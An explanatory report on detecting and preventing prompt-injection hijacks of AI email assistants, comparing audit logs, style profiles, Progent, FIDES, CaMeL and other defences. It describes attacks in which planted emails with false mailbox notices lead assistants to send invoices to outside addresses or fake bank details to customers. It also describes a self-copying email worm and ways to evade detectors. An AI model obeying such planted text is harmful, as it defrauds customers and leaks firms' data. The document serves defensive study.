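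Late alerts can still be useful against human intruders. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) covers 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organisations. The intruders stayed active for at least a day in 51% of the accounts and for at least a week in 37%. Only 11 accounts had sent email that Barracuda's detectors flagged as malicious. In seven of these, three days passed between the intruder's first login and the first phishing email. A firm could use those days for slower, more thorough checks.

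A planted email may leave no such interval, because the clerk's assistant can read it and send the unwanted message within a single task, perhaps in less than a minute. An overnight check can warn the customer afterwards, but it cannot stop the message.

### When the assistant writes the mail

Stringhini and Thonnard foresaw that IdentityMailer would flag email that human assistants sometimes write for executives, because the style would not match the executive's own. They suggested learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account. A firm could do the same for an AI assistant, and would probably have to, because otherwise the clerk would face many identity challenges in the first weeks of using it.

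However, the extra profile removes the real warning along with the false alarms. The assistant that writes the clerk's genuine payment reminders would also write the fake one, so both would match its profile. Unlike a human intruder, a hijacked assistant doesn't have to imitate anyone, because it can write as it always does.

The email's style may also be close to the clerk's own. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes assistants that use a user's old mail to draft new messages and, in one mode, send them without the user's review. Such drafts can pick up the user's greetings and stock phrases. Stringhini and Thonnard tested a much cruder form of imitation, which only adjusted how often certain words appeared. Their finding that 82% of imitations still failed is therefore probably too optimistic for mail that a language model has written from real examples.

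If the whole firm uses the same assistant, employees' mail is also likely to become more alike. IdentityMailer gives little weight to habits that colleagues share, so it would have fewer distinctive habits to judge by, even in honest mail. A firm would at least need to retrain its detector when it adopts the assistant. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on Enron mail did not work on another set of workplace emails until they trained it further on that set. The second set was artificial, and the classifier looked for suspicious content instead of an author's habits, but old office email seems an even worse guide to text from a language model.

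An email's style can still reveal a hijack when the attacker dictates the wording. In the contest with 839 attackers, the assistant had to send a prescribed text. Text that an attacker wrote for many mailboxes will probably not resemble the employee's usual mail. Style no longer helps if the assistant composes the message itself.

Sending time was weak evidence of a hijacked account even when the attackers were people. In the study by Ho and colleagues, all but three of the 180 incidents began on a working day. Fifteen came from accounts that had sent nothing in the previous month. Of the other 165, only 18 fell outside the hours when the owner had recently sent mail, and the times of the rest were distributed about like a random sample of the owner's own sending times. A hijacked assistant that acts while carrying out a clerk's request blends in at least as well, because she makes her requests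 during her working day. If she lets it answer routine mail overnight, a message at three in the morning soon becomes normal for her account too.

Checking for unusual recipients works better against a careless intruder than against a hijacked assistant. In 102 of the 154 hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues examined, the intruder had written to large numbers of people with little connection to the owner, or to much of the owner's organisation. A person has to do some reading to choose the right customer, whereas an assistant can search the mailbox for unpaid invoices and reply in the right thread.

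In Stringhini and Thonnard's imitation test, the profiles caught about as many attack emails even when the recipient was a colleague the user knew, because other features still gave the emails away. If an email also matches the user's writing style and usual sending hours, it may not differ from the profile in any way that would raise an alarm.

The number of recipients also becomes a less useful signal. Ho and colleagues estimate that the typical successful intruder emailed 542 colleagues for each new account he took over, which explains the mass mailings. An attacker who wants one payment from one customer needs only one convincing message. If he wants to reach hundreds of people, the assistant can write to each one separately, by name and under a different subject. A detector that counts the recipients of each email would count only one each time, so it would have to count messages over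 an hour or a day.

Shah and colleagues looked for intruders by recording the countries, states or provinces, and devices from which each employee normally signed in. They attributed a login to an intruder if it came from a new country, or from both a new state and a new device. In a manual check of 20 accounts, 94% of the logins attributed to intruders really were theirs. This method doesn't detect when a planted email hijacks the clerk's assistant, because the assistant connects from the same servers as on any other day. It could still help against a thief who uses a copied token on his own computer, if the mail service records where the token was used.

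### Signals that survive

An attacker can let the assistant handle the style, the hour and the choice of words, but he still has to get something out of the message. The most durable signals come from what he needs. Ho and colleagues used a similar idea when they looked for both a lure, the text that persuades the recipient, and an exploit, the harmful thing the recipient is supposed to act on. Their exploit was always a link. For a hijacked assistant it can be something else:

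- **A new recipient.** If the attacker wants the clerk's invoices, they have to reach an address that he can read. The strongest version of this signal is an address that nobody in the firm has ever written to. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also treats it as a warning sign when the address appeared only in an incoming email and not in the user's request.
- **New payment details.** A fraudulent invoice has to name an account that the attacker controls. Software can compare the account number in an outgoing message with the firm's own list of accounts, however well the assistant has written the rest. This check needs no profile of the clerk at all.
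- **Unusual data.** The firm can compare the number and size of attachments, and the presence of sensitive terms, with what the sender normally sends. Chung and colleagues used features of this kind in their second trial, based on the sender's previous six months. A clerk who usually attaches one invoice has little reason to attach 60.
- **A hidden copy.** IdentityMailer looked only at the To and Cc fields, so it would have missed a Bcc recipient, whereas Ho and colleagues included Bcc recipients in their count. If the same outside address receives hidden copies of unrelated messages, an honest explanation is hard to think of, apart from an archive or customer database that the firm has set up itself.
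- **The same change in many mailboxes.** If the assistants of 30 employees write to the same unfamiliar address in one morning, each message may look harmless alone. A profile of a single sender can't show this pattern, but the firm's mail log can.

Each signal has gaps. Checking for new recipients misses a false invoice sent to a regular customer, and it misses an attacker who has already exchanged a few ordinary emails with the firm. A search for account numbers can miss those inside a picture or a password-protected file. The altered postmark-mcp connector sent its hidden copies through an outside mail service, so the firm's own server could not record them. None of these signals detects stolen data that leaves in a web request.

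Legitimate mail also triggers these signals. Suppose that 1% of the example firm's messages go to an address that is new to the whole firm. That makes 2,000 alerts a day, too many to investigate. If 1% of those messages also contain invoices or account data, requiring both signals reduces the alerts to 20 a day, or 600 in 30 days. The percentages are invented, but they show why a firm would combine signals and why even a sensible combination can produce far more alerts than the 24 in the earlier calculation.

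### Asking whether she meant to send it

Twenty alerts a day are a burden for a security team, but not if each alert goes to the employee whose account sent the message. If the alerts were spread evenly over 5,000 employees, each person would be asked about a message once every 250 days. People in accounts and sales would be asked more often, but still far less than IdentityMailer's three or more times a day.

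The identity challenge can fail to stop a hijacked assistant because it checks who owns the account, not whether the owner wanted to send the message. Suppose a planted email makes the clerk's assistant write to a customer, and IdentityMailer holds the message because it looks unusual. A code appears on her phone. She is at her desk and has just asked the assistant to do some work, so she enters the code. This proves that she owns the account, and the unwanted message goes out. The system also records the message as genuinely hers, which makes a similar one less likely to trigger a challenge.

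The challenge still works against an intruder who has the employee's password or a copied token, if the mail server holds his message until she confirms it. The code goes to her phone, and she knows she isn't sending anything. Stringhini and Thonnard mention that a user may refuse to confirm because she recognises an attack. With a hijacked assistant, she can recognise the attack only if she sees the message before it is sent.

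A useful confirmation request would show the employee the message itself, with every recipient, attachment and account number, and ask whether she wants to send it. This would also catch an account statement addressed to the wrong Anna, which no identity check can detect. The mail server should take these details from the message it is about to deliver, because the assistant's summary could be false and an altered connector could add a recipient after the assistant has finished.

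The clerk may still approve a bad message out of habit, especially if most of the messages she is asked about are harmless. She may also be away when the assistant tries to send mail overnight, so the message has to wait until morning. However, her original request to the assistant partly shows whether she wanted the message sent, and software can compare the two before anyone has to interrupt her.

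## Checking a message before the assistant sends it

Software that runs alongside the assistant can make this comparison because, unlike a mail server, it has access to the clerk's request, the emails the assistant has read, and the tool call the model proposes. It can also block the call before the unwanted message is created.

Suppose an attacker emails the clerk under the paper supplier's name, and she asks her assistant to answer the supplier's latest question about an invoice. The email contains an ordinary question and a false notice about a fault in her mailbox. The notice leads the assistant to propose sending 60 invoices to an outside address. In a variant of the attack, the assistant proposes sending a regular customer new bank details. Some checks stop the invoice theft but miss the fraud against the customer.

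### Comparing the action with the request

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards for AI agents. Before the assistant acts, AlignmentCheck examines the assistant's recorded reasoning and proposed action for signs of prompt injection or a departure from the user's goal. The clerk asked for a reply to one supplier, so a message with 60 invoices to someone else should look out of place.

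However, the record can make the theft look reasonable. Wu and colleagues had two people read the models' reasoning in all 353 of their successful attacks. Every time, the reasoning accepted the false notice as true, identified the fault as holding up the user's task, and treated the attacker's action as the repair. The assistant therefore appears to be trying to finish the clerk's task, whether a person or a program reads the record.

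Another approach checks only the tool call and ignores the reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the tool's name and the contents of its fields with a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the assistant has read any mail. For the clerk's request, the rules might allow a search for the supplier's emails and a message to the supplier's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The theft and the fraud both fail because neither message goes to the supplier, but a reply to the supplier that contained a false sentence would still pass.

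Many requests don't specify everything the assistant will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to do the tasks listed in a particular email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail, posted on the chat service Slack, so the language model has to propose broader rules. But if an attacker has planted text in one of the recent emails, the model may also propose a rule that helps the attacker.

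Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another does not. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. An attacker who fools the model that writes the rules still can't get his own address added unless somebody approves it. The guarantee covers only changes, so if the first version of the rules lets the assistant write to anyone, the attacker can have it write to him without changing them.

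In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the assistant still completed about as many legitimate tasks. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software automatically approve every change that widened the rules. When a person reviewed those changes instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of all rule changes needed approval.

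### Eleven defences against the same emails

Wu and colleagues tested both systems and nine other defences on the false notices from their own experiment, using the same 480 trials for each.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Four general ways of marking email text or warning the model about it | 342 to 350 | 71.25% to 72.92% |
| Three text detectors | 334 to 341 | 69.58% to 71.04% |
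| Instruction not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.5% |
| Progent | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | 0 | 0% |

The text detectors barely helped, but at least one of them was used only to warn the assistant. When the detector designed for false mailbox notices flagged an email as high-risk, Wu and colleagues put a warning above the email and passed both to the assistant. The successful attacks therefore include those the detector missed and those where the assistant read the warning and went ahead anyway. A firm that withheld flagged emails might stop more attacks, but it would also withhold some genuine notices about failed deliveries.

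AlignmentCheck prevented about half of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Progent prevented 64%, compared with 97% on AgentDojo. Wu and colleagues attribute the attacks that still succeeded to the false notice, which can prompt an action that is within the assistant's permissions and seems relevant to the task, even though the reason for it is untrue.

Progent may also control outgoing mail better than the 26.67% suggests. In a quarter of the trials, the attacker wanted the assistant to give its user a false answer, and Shi and colleagues did not design Progent to stop attacks that change only what the assistant writes. Wu and colleagues report Progent's results by model, not by the attacker's aim, so some of the 128 successful attacks may have involved no email.

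Wu and colleagues do not report how much legitimate work each defence blocked. This is a more serious gap in the comparison for anyone choosing a product, because a defence that refused every tool call would also score 0%.

### Asking the mail server

EmailStateGuard, which Wu and colleagues built themselves, checks the attacker's claim before it considers the action:

1. When the assistant is about to act on a claim about the mailbox, the guard asks the mail server for the facts over an authenticated connection. It can find out whether the mailbox is available, how many messages it holds, and whether the server has a record of a failed delivery. Some servers also report how much storage is in use.
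2. If the server's records contradict the claim, the guard blocks the action.
3. If the claim is true, the guard checks whether the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action fit the user's request and make sense as a response. A full mailbox is no reason to send private emails to a stranger.

For the planted supplier email, the server reports no fault, so the guard blocks the message with the 60 invoices. A convincing notice doesn't change this, because the attacker can email the clerk but can't alter the server's records.

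The result of 0 out of 480 is impressive but narrow. The same researchers designed the attack and the guard, and their attack depends on a claim that a mail server can check. If the attacker's email instead says that a supplier has changed banks, the server has no record to compare it with. Only the third step could then help, but Wu and colleagues tested the steps together, so their result doesn't show how much that step would stop alone. Many published defences have failed against adaptive attackers, who revise their messages until they get past a particular defence.

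Even for false mailbox notices, the true success rate may be above zero. Wu and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.79%, but they treat the 480 trials as independent. If only the 120 different messages count, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3%.

The underlying method is still useful for other claims. A firm could check new bank details against its accounting system in the same way.

### Text that copies itself

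Another check compares what the model has read with what it writes, and needs neither the user's request nor a trusted record. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed this check in *Here Comes The AI Worm* to stop Morris II, their experimental email worm.

Morris II relies on assistants that store incoming mail in a searchable database and retrieve related messages when they write new ones. The planted text has three parts. One gets the model to obey, one makes it copy the whole text into its output, and one describes the harm, such as collecting private details from other emails. If w is the planted text and p the stolen information, the model G behaves roughly like this:

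G(ordinary text + w) → ordinary text + w + p

The assistant sends the result as an email, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can start again there. In the experiments, the worm reached a new assistant about once in every five emails that the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and that it shows the worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email systems. Cohen and colleagues ran the worm only on an application they had built, to avoid releasing it.

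Their detector, the Virtual Donkey, looks for similarities between the model's input and output, because a worm has to copy itself to spread. It detected every worm in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate messages. Cohen and colleagues report that it still worked on worms with different opening commands or other harmful aims, and on a second collection of emails.

A false-positive rate of 1.5% is high for a busy firm. If assistants wrote all 200,000 of the example firm's daily messages, the detector would flag 3,000 legitimate ones a day. Legitimate email contains a lot of copied text because people forward messages, quote them in replies and repeat invoice numbers. A firm could exempt quoted passages, but a worm could then evade the detector by putting its text in one.

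The obvious way to evade such a detector is to have each assistant reword the planted instructions, so that a comparison of wording finds less and less in common. Comparing meaning would be harder to evade but would probably cause more false alarms, because a good reply is about the same subject as the email it answers. The worm would keep spreading only if its instructions survived the rewording. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing, so this is a realistic concern. The variations that Cohen and colleagues list do not include a worm that rewrites itself, so their perfect detection rate shouldn't be assumed to apply to one.

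The planted supplier email would escape the detector without any rewriting, because it doesn't need to spread. The outgoing message would contain the firm's own invoices, which are normal in a clerk's mail, and none of the planted instructions. The assistant only has to copy the address for the invoices unchanged from the attacker's email.

### Where the recipient's address came from

A provenance check follows that address. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches two labels to every piece of data the assistant handles. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read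 the result. If R(x) is the set of people allowed to read x, then:

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Before the assistant sends a message, software checks the labels against fixed rules. The decision to send and the recipient's address must come from trusted data, such as the user's request, but the text of the message may draw on untrusted email. Every recipient must also be allowed to read everything in the message.

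These rules stop both versions of the attack on the clerk. The outside address came from the planted email, so the assistant can't send the invoices to it. The regular customer's address may come from the firm's own records, but the rules still block the message because the decision to write to him came from the planted email.

An ordinary assistant could do very little under such rules. Once its model has read one outside email, everything the model produces counts as untrusted, including a harmless reply. FIDES avoids this by giving the main model a placeholder in place of the email's text. The clerk's request would then go like this:

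1. The main model searches for the supplier's latest email. It sees that an email exists, but not what it says.
2. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to draft an answer. The second model reads the planted text and may well be fooled by it.
3. The draft comes back as another placeholder. The main model calls the sending tool with the supplier's address from the firm's records and the placeholder as the text.
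4. The software checks the labels, inserts the draft and sends the message.

The second model can't send the invoices anywhere, because it can only produce text. If the main model needs a fact about an email, such as whether it contains a meeting request, the second model can return just yes or no. An attacker might still falsify that answer, but he can't fit an address or instructions into it.

The rule about readers is harder to use in an accounts department. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. Suppose only the supplier and the clerk may read the supplier's question, and only the clerk and the head of finance may read the payment schedule. A reply that draws on both may then go only to the clerk. To tell suppliers when it will pay, the firm would have to label payment dates as open to them or let the clerk make an exception. *Enterprise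 AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* also argues that an assistant's access should depend on who takes part in the exchange. Any firm that adopts this idea will have to make many such decisions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also controls where data can go. A language model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and the software that runs the program checks where the data in each tool call came from. The steps for the clerk's reply would come from her request, so the planted email could not add a step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the method requires no change to the model. It also explains that general permission to use email is not enough, because planted text can get sensitive data out in a plausible message. One of its criticisms is that Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance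 where data can flow.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the labels are correct and the rules are in force, planted text can't choose the recipient in FIDES, no matter how persuasive it is. This is a stronger assurance than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers happened to try. It has limits, though:

- **False content.** A planted email can still distort a summary or put a false sentence into a reply to the right person. A firm could require the text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could no longer summarise outside mail for anyone.
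- **Indirect leaks.** The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that the assistant passes on directly. Someone who can see which actions the assistant takes, or when, may still learn a little from them.
- **Other routes into the mailbox.** Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the assistant's own setup are trustworthy. An intruder who types into the clerk's assistant would therefore have his requests labelled as trusted. An altered connector could add a hidden recipient after the check.
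- **Wrong labels.** A firm might want to trust email from its own staff, but a hijacked colleague's mail would then be trusted too.

Sender checks don't fully solve the labelling problem. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) notes that the usual mail tools give an assistant the visible From line but not the results of those checks. The labelling software would have to get the results elsewhere, and even a message that passes the checks can carry planted text. In their tests, Costa and colleagues cautiously treated every field that an attack could use as untrusted.

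### The loss of usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules in force, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers excluded all three after inspecting them. Across all the assistants they tested, they excluded recorded successes because the software had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. One permitted action was sending a Slack message that contained no link and no confidential data, so the count of zero depends partly on what the researchers chose to allow.

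When FIDES relied on placeholders alone, with the rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the main model could open a placeholder and read the planted text.

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages weight each kind of task equally.

| Kind of task | No protection | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
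| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary assistant under the same kind of rules. That is a fair comparison for a firm that has already decided on such rules. For a firm with no protection yet, task completion would fall from 84% to 50%, which is hard to call the "modest loss in utility" described in the paper's conclusion. The loss was smaller for email, calendar and file tasks, at 16 points.

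The banking result matters most for the clerk. Many of the banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to arrange a payment. The rules are supposed to prevent this, since a file from outside could contain any instructions. The assistant had to choose its actions according to what it read in 43.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the email, calendar and file tasks. A clerk who pays invoices all day does many tasks like these, so a provenance check would often require her permission.

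Better models reduce part of the loss. GPT-4o sometimes confused the placeholders or made a needless tool call that brought in untrusted data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than either, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

### A list of approved recipients

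A firm can get some of the same protection from a much simpler rule that lets the assistant send email only to addresses on an approved list. Progent supports fixed rules like this. An administrator can set them for the whole firm, and the rules that a language model writes for a particular task can't override them.

The list would stop the theft from the clerk's mailbox, because the attacker's address isn't on it, but it would not stop the fraud, because the regular customer is on the list. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, a list would also have blocked the data theft but not the phishing mail to the victim's contacts. A list also fails if the attacker controls an approved supplier's account and can read what arrives there.

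If the software adds everyone who has written to the clerk to the list of approved addresses, an attacker can get onto it by sending her one harmless email. Approving a whole domain is reasonable for a supplier with its own domain, but approving a free mail provider's domain would admit anybody with an account there. The safest source of addresses is the firm's own customer and supplier records, as long as the assistant can't edit them. The check also has to cover the Cc and Bcc fields.

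If 1% of messages go to new addresses, as in the earlier example, the list would block a message from the clerk's assistant about once every two and a half days. She could send that message herself or ask for the address to be added. For someone in sales who writes to strangers all day, the list would be close to useless. It suits accounts, where new recipients are rare and mistakes are expensive, but is a poor default for the whole firm.

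### Asking the clerk

None of these checks can classify every message, and the usual solution is to ask the user about the rest. Careful human review can work very well in a test. The person who reviewed Progent's rules reduced the attack success rate to zero by removing every inappropriate permission. But an accounts clerk with 30 payments to finish before lunch may review less carefully.

There is little direct evidence on how the employee would behave when asked to approve a message. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them properly, but they did not measure it. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, 12 attacks stopped at a request for confirmation. If users had approved all 12, the overall attack success rate would have risen only from 73.54% to 76%. Confirmation made little difference in those trials mainly because the assistants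 rarely asked for it.

If employees had to approve everything their assistants sent, they would probably stop reading the requests closely by the second week, because almost none would be malicious. In the example firm, one message in six million came from a hijacked assistant. Each employee would approve about 1,200 messages a month, so an average employee would see a malicious one once in 5,000 months, or more than 400 years.

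Asking for approval less often should therefore make each request more effective. Progent can automatically approve changes for tools that a firm considers safe and request approval only for the rest. An assistant could likewise send routine replies to approved recipients without asking, and stop for approval when an address is new or a message contains payment details. Wu and colleagues describe mandatory approval as a trade-off, because stopping for every high-risk action interrupts the automation people wanted from the assistant.

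The request should also give the clerk information she can judge without understanding prompt injection. A window that only asks whether to send an email to an unfamiliar address doesn't help her much, especially if the assistant has just told her that the mailbox needs repair. A provenance check could alert her by adding that the address appears only in an email that arrived from outside the firm that morning, and that she didn't mention it in her instructions to the assistant.

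The clerk's approval is weaker protection against the fraud, because the planted email may have fooled her as well as the assistant. If she believes the firm has changed banks, she will approve a message telling customers so. Before a message about changed payment details goes out, a second person who is not working from the clerk's inbox should compare the account number with the accounting system.

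## Logs, agent identities and the response to an incident

Suppose those checks fail and a customer receives an email from the clerk with new bank details. He finds it odd and calls her. She doesn't remember writing it, but her Sent Items folder has a copy. To find out what happened, the firm needs records from both the mail service and the assistant, and some of them may not exist.

### What Microsoft 365 records

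Exchange, the mail service in Microsoft 365, can create an audit record when an account sends a message, opens mail or creates an inbox rule. The main fields Microsoft lists include the user, time, IP address, session, account type and client (the program that connected). Firms once needed a premium licence to get records of sent messages, but Microsoft has extended these records to standard licences.

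When the clerk writes a message in the web version of Outlook, the audit record contains her name and the program she used. The record should also show her name if an assistant sends a message with her delegated token, with only the client details being different. Microsoft's *Introducing ActorInfoString in Exchange Online audit logs* describes a field, added in May 2025, that identifies the client, device or application behind each action. App-only access is easier to recognise because Exchange has a separate account type for applications.

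A browser agent such as Atlas is harder to tell apart from the clerk, because both presumably use the web version of Outlook. Walston's *Double agents* examined the agent mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. Its browser ran on hosted servers, so an investigator can look for sign-ins from an outside network. A browser agent on the clerk's own computer would probably also share her internet address.

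Microsoft says Copilot's own audit records show who used it, when and in which program, and list the emails and files it opened to answer the request. For each email or file, a yes-or-no field shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection. A "yes" would lead the investigator to the planted email, but an email marked "no" could still contain an injection, since the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter.

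Copilot's records contain an identifier for each prompt and answer, but not the text, which a Microsoft data security tool tries to retrieve separately. The common fields don't include recipients either. According to a Microsoft notice, Copilot Chat has, since early summer 2026, opened an Outlook form in which the user can edit and send an email. A message sent this way should leave one record in Copilot and another in Exchange, and the investigator may have to match the two by user and time.

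### When two companies hold the evidence

If the clerk uses Claude with Gmail, Google handles the mail, while Anthropic has her request and the assistant's answer. A firm can download such records through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains that for these two products, prompts, responses and tool calls are in one session record. An investigator could then see the clerk's request alongside the tool call that followed it. Anthropic's ordinary audit-log export is much less useful here because it covers the past 180 days and leaves out the content of chats.

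OpenAI has a similar compliance service for ChatGPT. Its records can include a request to a connected app and information about the response, according to *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Coverage varies by app, so OpenAI advises customers to check which records are available for each app before relying on the logs.

Smaller firms may not have these records. OpenAI offers its compliance service only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, and Anthropic offers its Compliance API only on Claude Enterprise and the Claude Platform. A firm on Claude's Team plan can let the assistant send Gmail messages but can't use the Compliance API to find out why it sent one. Microsoft can log employees' use of other companies' assistants, but it charges for each record and keeps the records for 180 days.

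The table lists what the investigator needs.

| Information | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| User | Exchange record | Whether she or an assistant sent the message |
| Assistant | Client fields in Exchange; agent's name and identifier in Copilot's record | A browser agent may look like the user |
| Token | Session and internet address in Exchange | The main fields don't identify the token itself |
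| Triggering request | Chat text or the vendor's session record | The text may be in another system or unavailable on a smaller plan |
| Content read | Copilot's list of opened emails and files; Exchange's record of opened mail | Entries lost through faults in the log |
| Tool call | Vendor's session record | Changes a connector made afterwards |
| Recipients | Mail server's delivery log | Messages sent through an outside service |

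### Missing entries

In July 2025 Zack Korman, the technical head of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log recording the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this depended on a small detail of the user's request. Korman found the fault by accident while testing his own company's product, so ordinary employees could have caused gaps in the log without knowing it, and a dishonest employee could have caused them deliberately.

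Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled a full repair for 17 August 2025, but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* also reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected firms nor the public. Korman's example involved files, and he does not describe a test with email. Still, the lack of an entry for a document in a Copilot log from before the repair is poor evidence that Copilot never opened it.

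Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a different fault, in Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. In August 2025, four kinds of administrative change did not appear in the audit log. Someone with permission to edit an assistant could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the new version without leaving a record of these changes. Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November, Datadog found that changes to the sign-in requirement and the conversation log, the two an intruder would most want to hide, were again missing from the audit log. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem, and the entries were still unreliable in March 2026.

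Logs also expire. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives a limit of 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence. The CoSnitch weakness stayed open for about eight months. By the time a weakness like that becomes public, a firm with the 180-day limit has already lost the earliest records.

Outside researchers found both faults by carrying out an action and checking whether it appeared in the log. A firm can do the same before an incident. It could have an assistant in a test account read a marked email and send a message, and the firm could then try to fill in every row of the table above from the logs.

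### Borrowed and separate identities

Attribution is difficult mainly because the assistant acts under the clerk's identity. The firm could instead give the assistant its own account, linked to the clerk as the person it works for. The log would then list the assistant's actions under its own name, and the firm could suspend that account without locking the clerk out of her mailbox. Microsoft offers such identities as Entra Agent ID. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, also allows a token to name both the user and the software acting for her, though this helps an investigator only if the mail service records both names.

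An assistant with its own account can still act under an employee's identity. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Tag, one of its products for organisations, describe how an administrator can connect Google services through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. For Gmail, the administrator enters the address of a user for the service account to impersonate. If that user is the clerk, the assistant has its own key but acts in her mailbox as her. Its access doesn't depend on her password, so the firm can't shut it out by changing that password.

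OpenAI lets ChatGPT send plain-text email from, or on behalf of, a shared or delegated Outlook mailbox if the user's permissions allow it. If the whole accounts department uses one address, the investigator also has to work out which employee's assistant sent the message.

The security firm Huntress recommends giving every agent its own identity, and its *AI Agent Security Risks* describes two cases that support this advice. In one investigation, Huntress found OpenClaw agents in firms' Microsoft accounts with permissions as broad as those of powerful administrative tools. Often, an employee had granted an agent access to a mailbox or calendar with a single click, and nobody had reviewed the permissions. In another case, an employee asked OpenAI's Codex to repair a computer that criminals had already compromised. Codex's commands looked like the attacker's, so Huntress's analysts had to tell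 the two apart by hand.

A separate identity for the assistant would have made that sorting easier, but it doesn't prevent a hijack, because the assistant still has to read the clerk's mail. The log would show which software sent the message, but not whether the clerk wanted it sent.

### Who may let an assistant send

At first, Claude could read and draft Gmail messages but not send them. 9to5Google reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had added sending, with a setting for whether Claude needs approval. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the connection first. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* in late October, Claude needed approval by default before every send, reply or forward, although owners could let members turn this requirement off.

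By late November, Anthropic had limited that default to sessions outside Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless the organisation requires approval or an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A firm on the Team plan that had relied on the old default should check its settings. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the change reached them.

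Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent. In early December, one page still described the Gmail connector as read-only and unable to send mail. An administrator who read only that page might approve the connection without realising that Claude could send mail.

Anthropic defends the change with an experiment on how carefully people review permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked it 937 times (89%). Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands. This supports the concern that a busy clerk will approve messages without reading them.

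The testers rejected only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer's command is harder to read than a bank account number. An accounts clerk might do better with a message that affects her own customers. The study did not test this, and Anthropic states that the figures apply only to Claude Code, its programming tool.

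Anthropic commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs, again of programming tools. Each of three Claude models in Auto mode faced 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded. Without Auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the test shows little about how much protection the automated check adds. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

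Users have been able to send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web since June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, from asking before every action to allowing all of them. Unless another policy applies, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically and may ask for confirmation of higher-risk ones. OpenAI says that sending an email may need extra review, but doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask every time. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer could read the exact message before allowing ChatGPT to send it.

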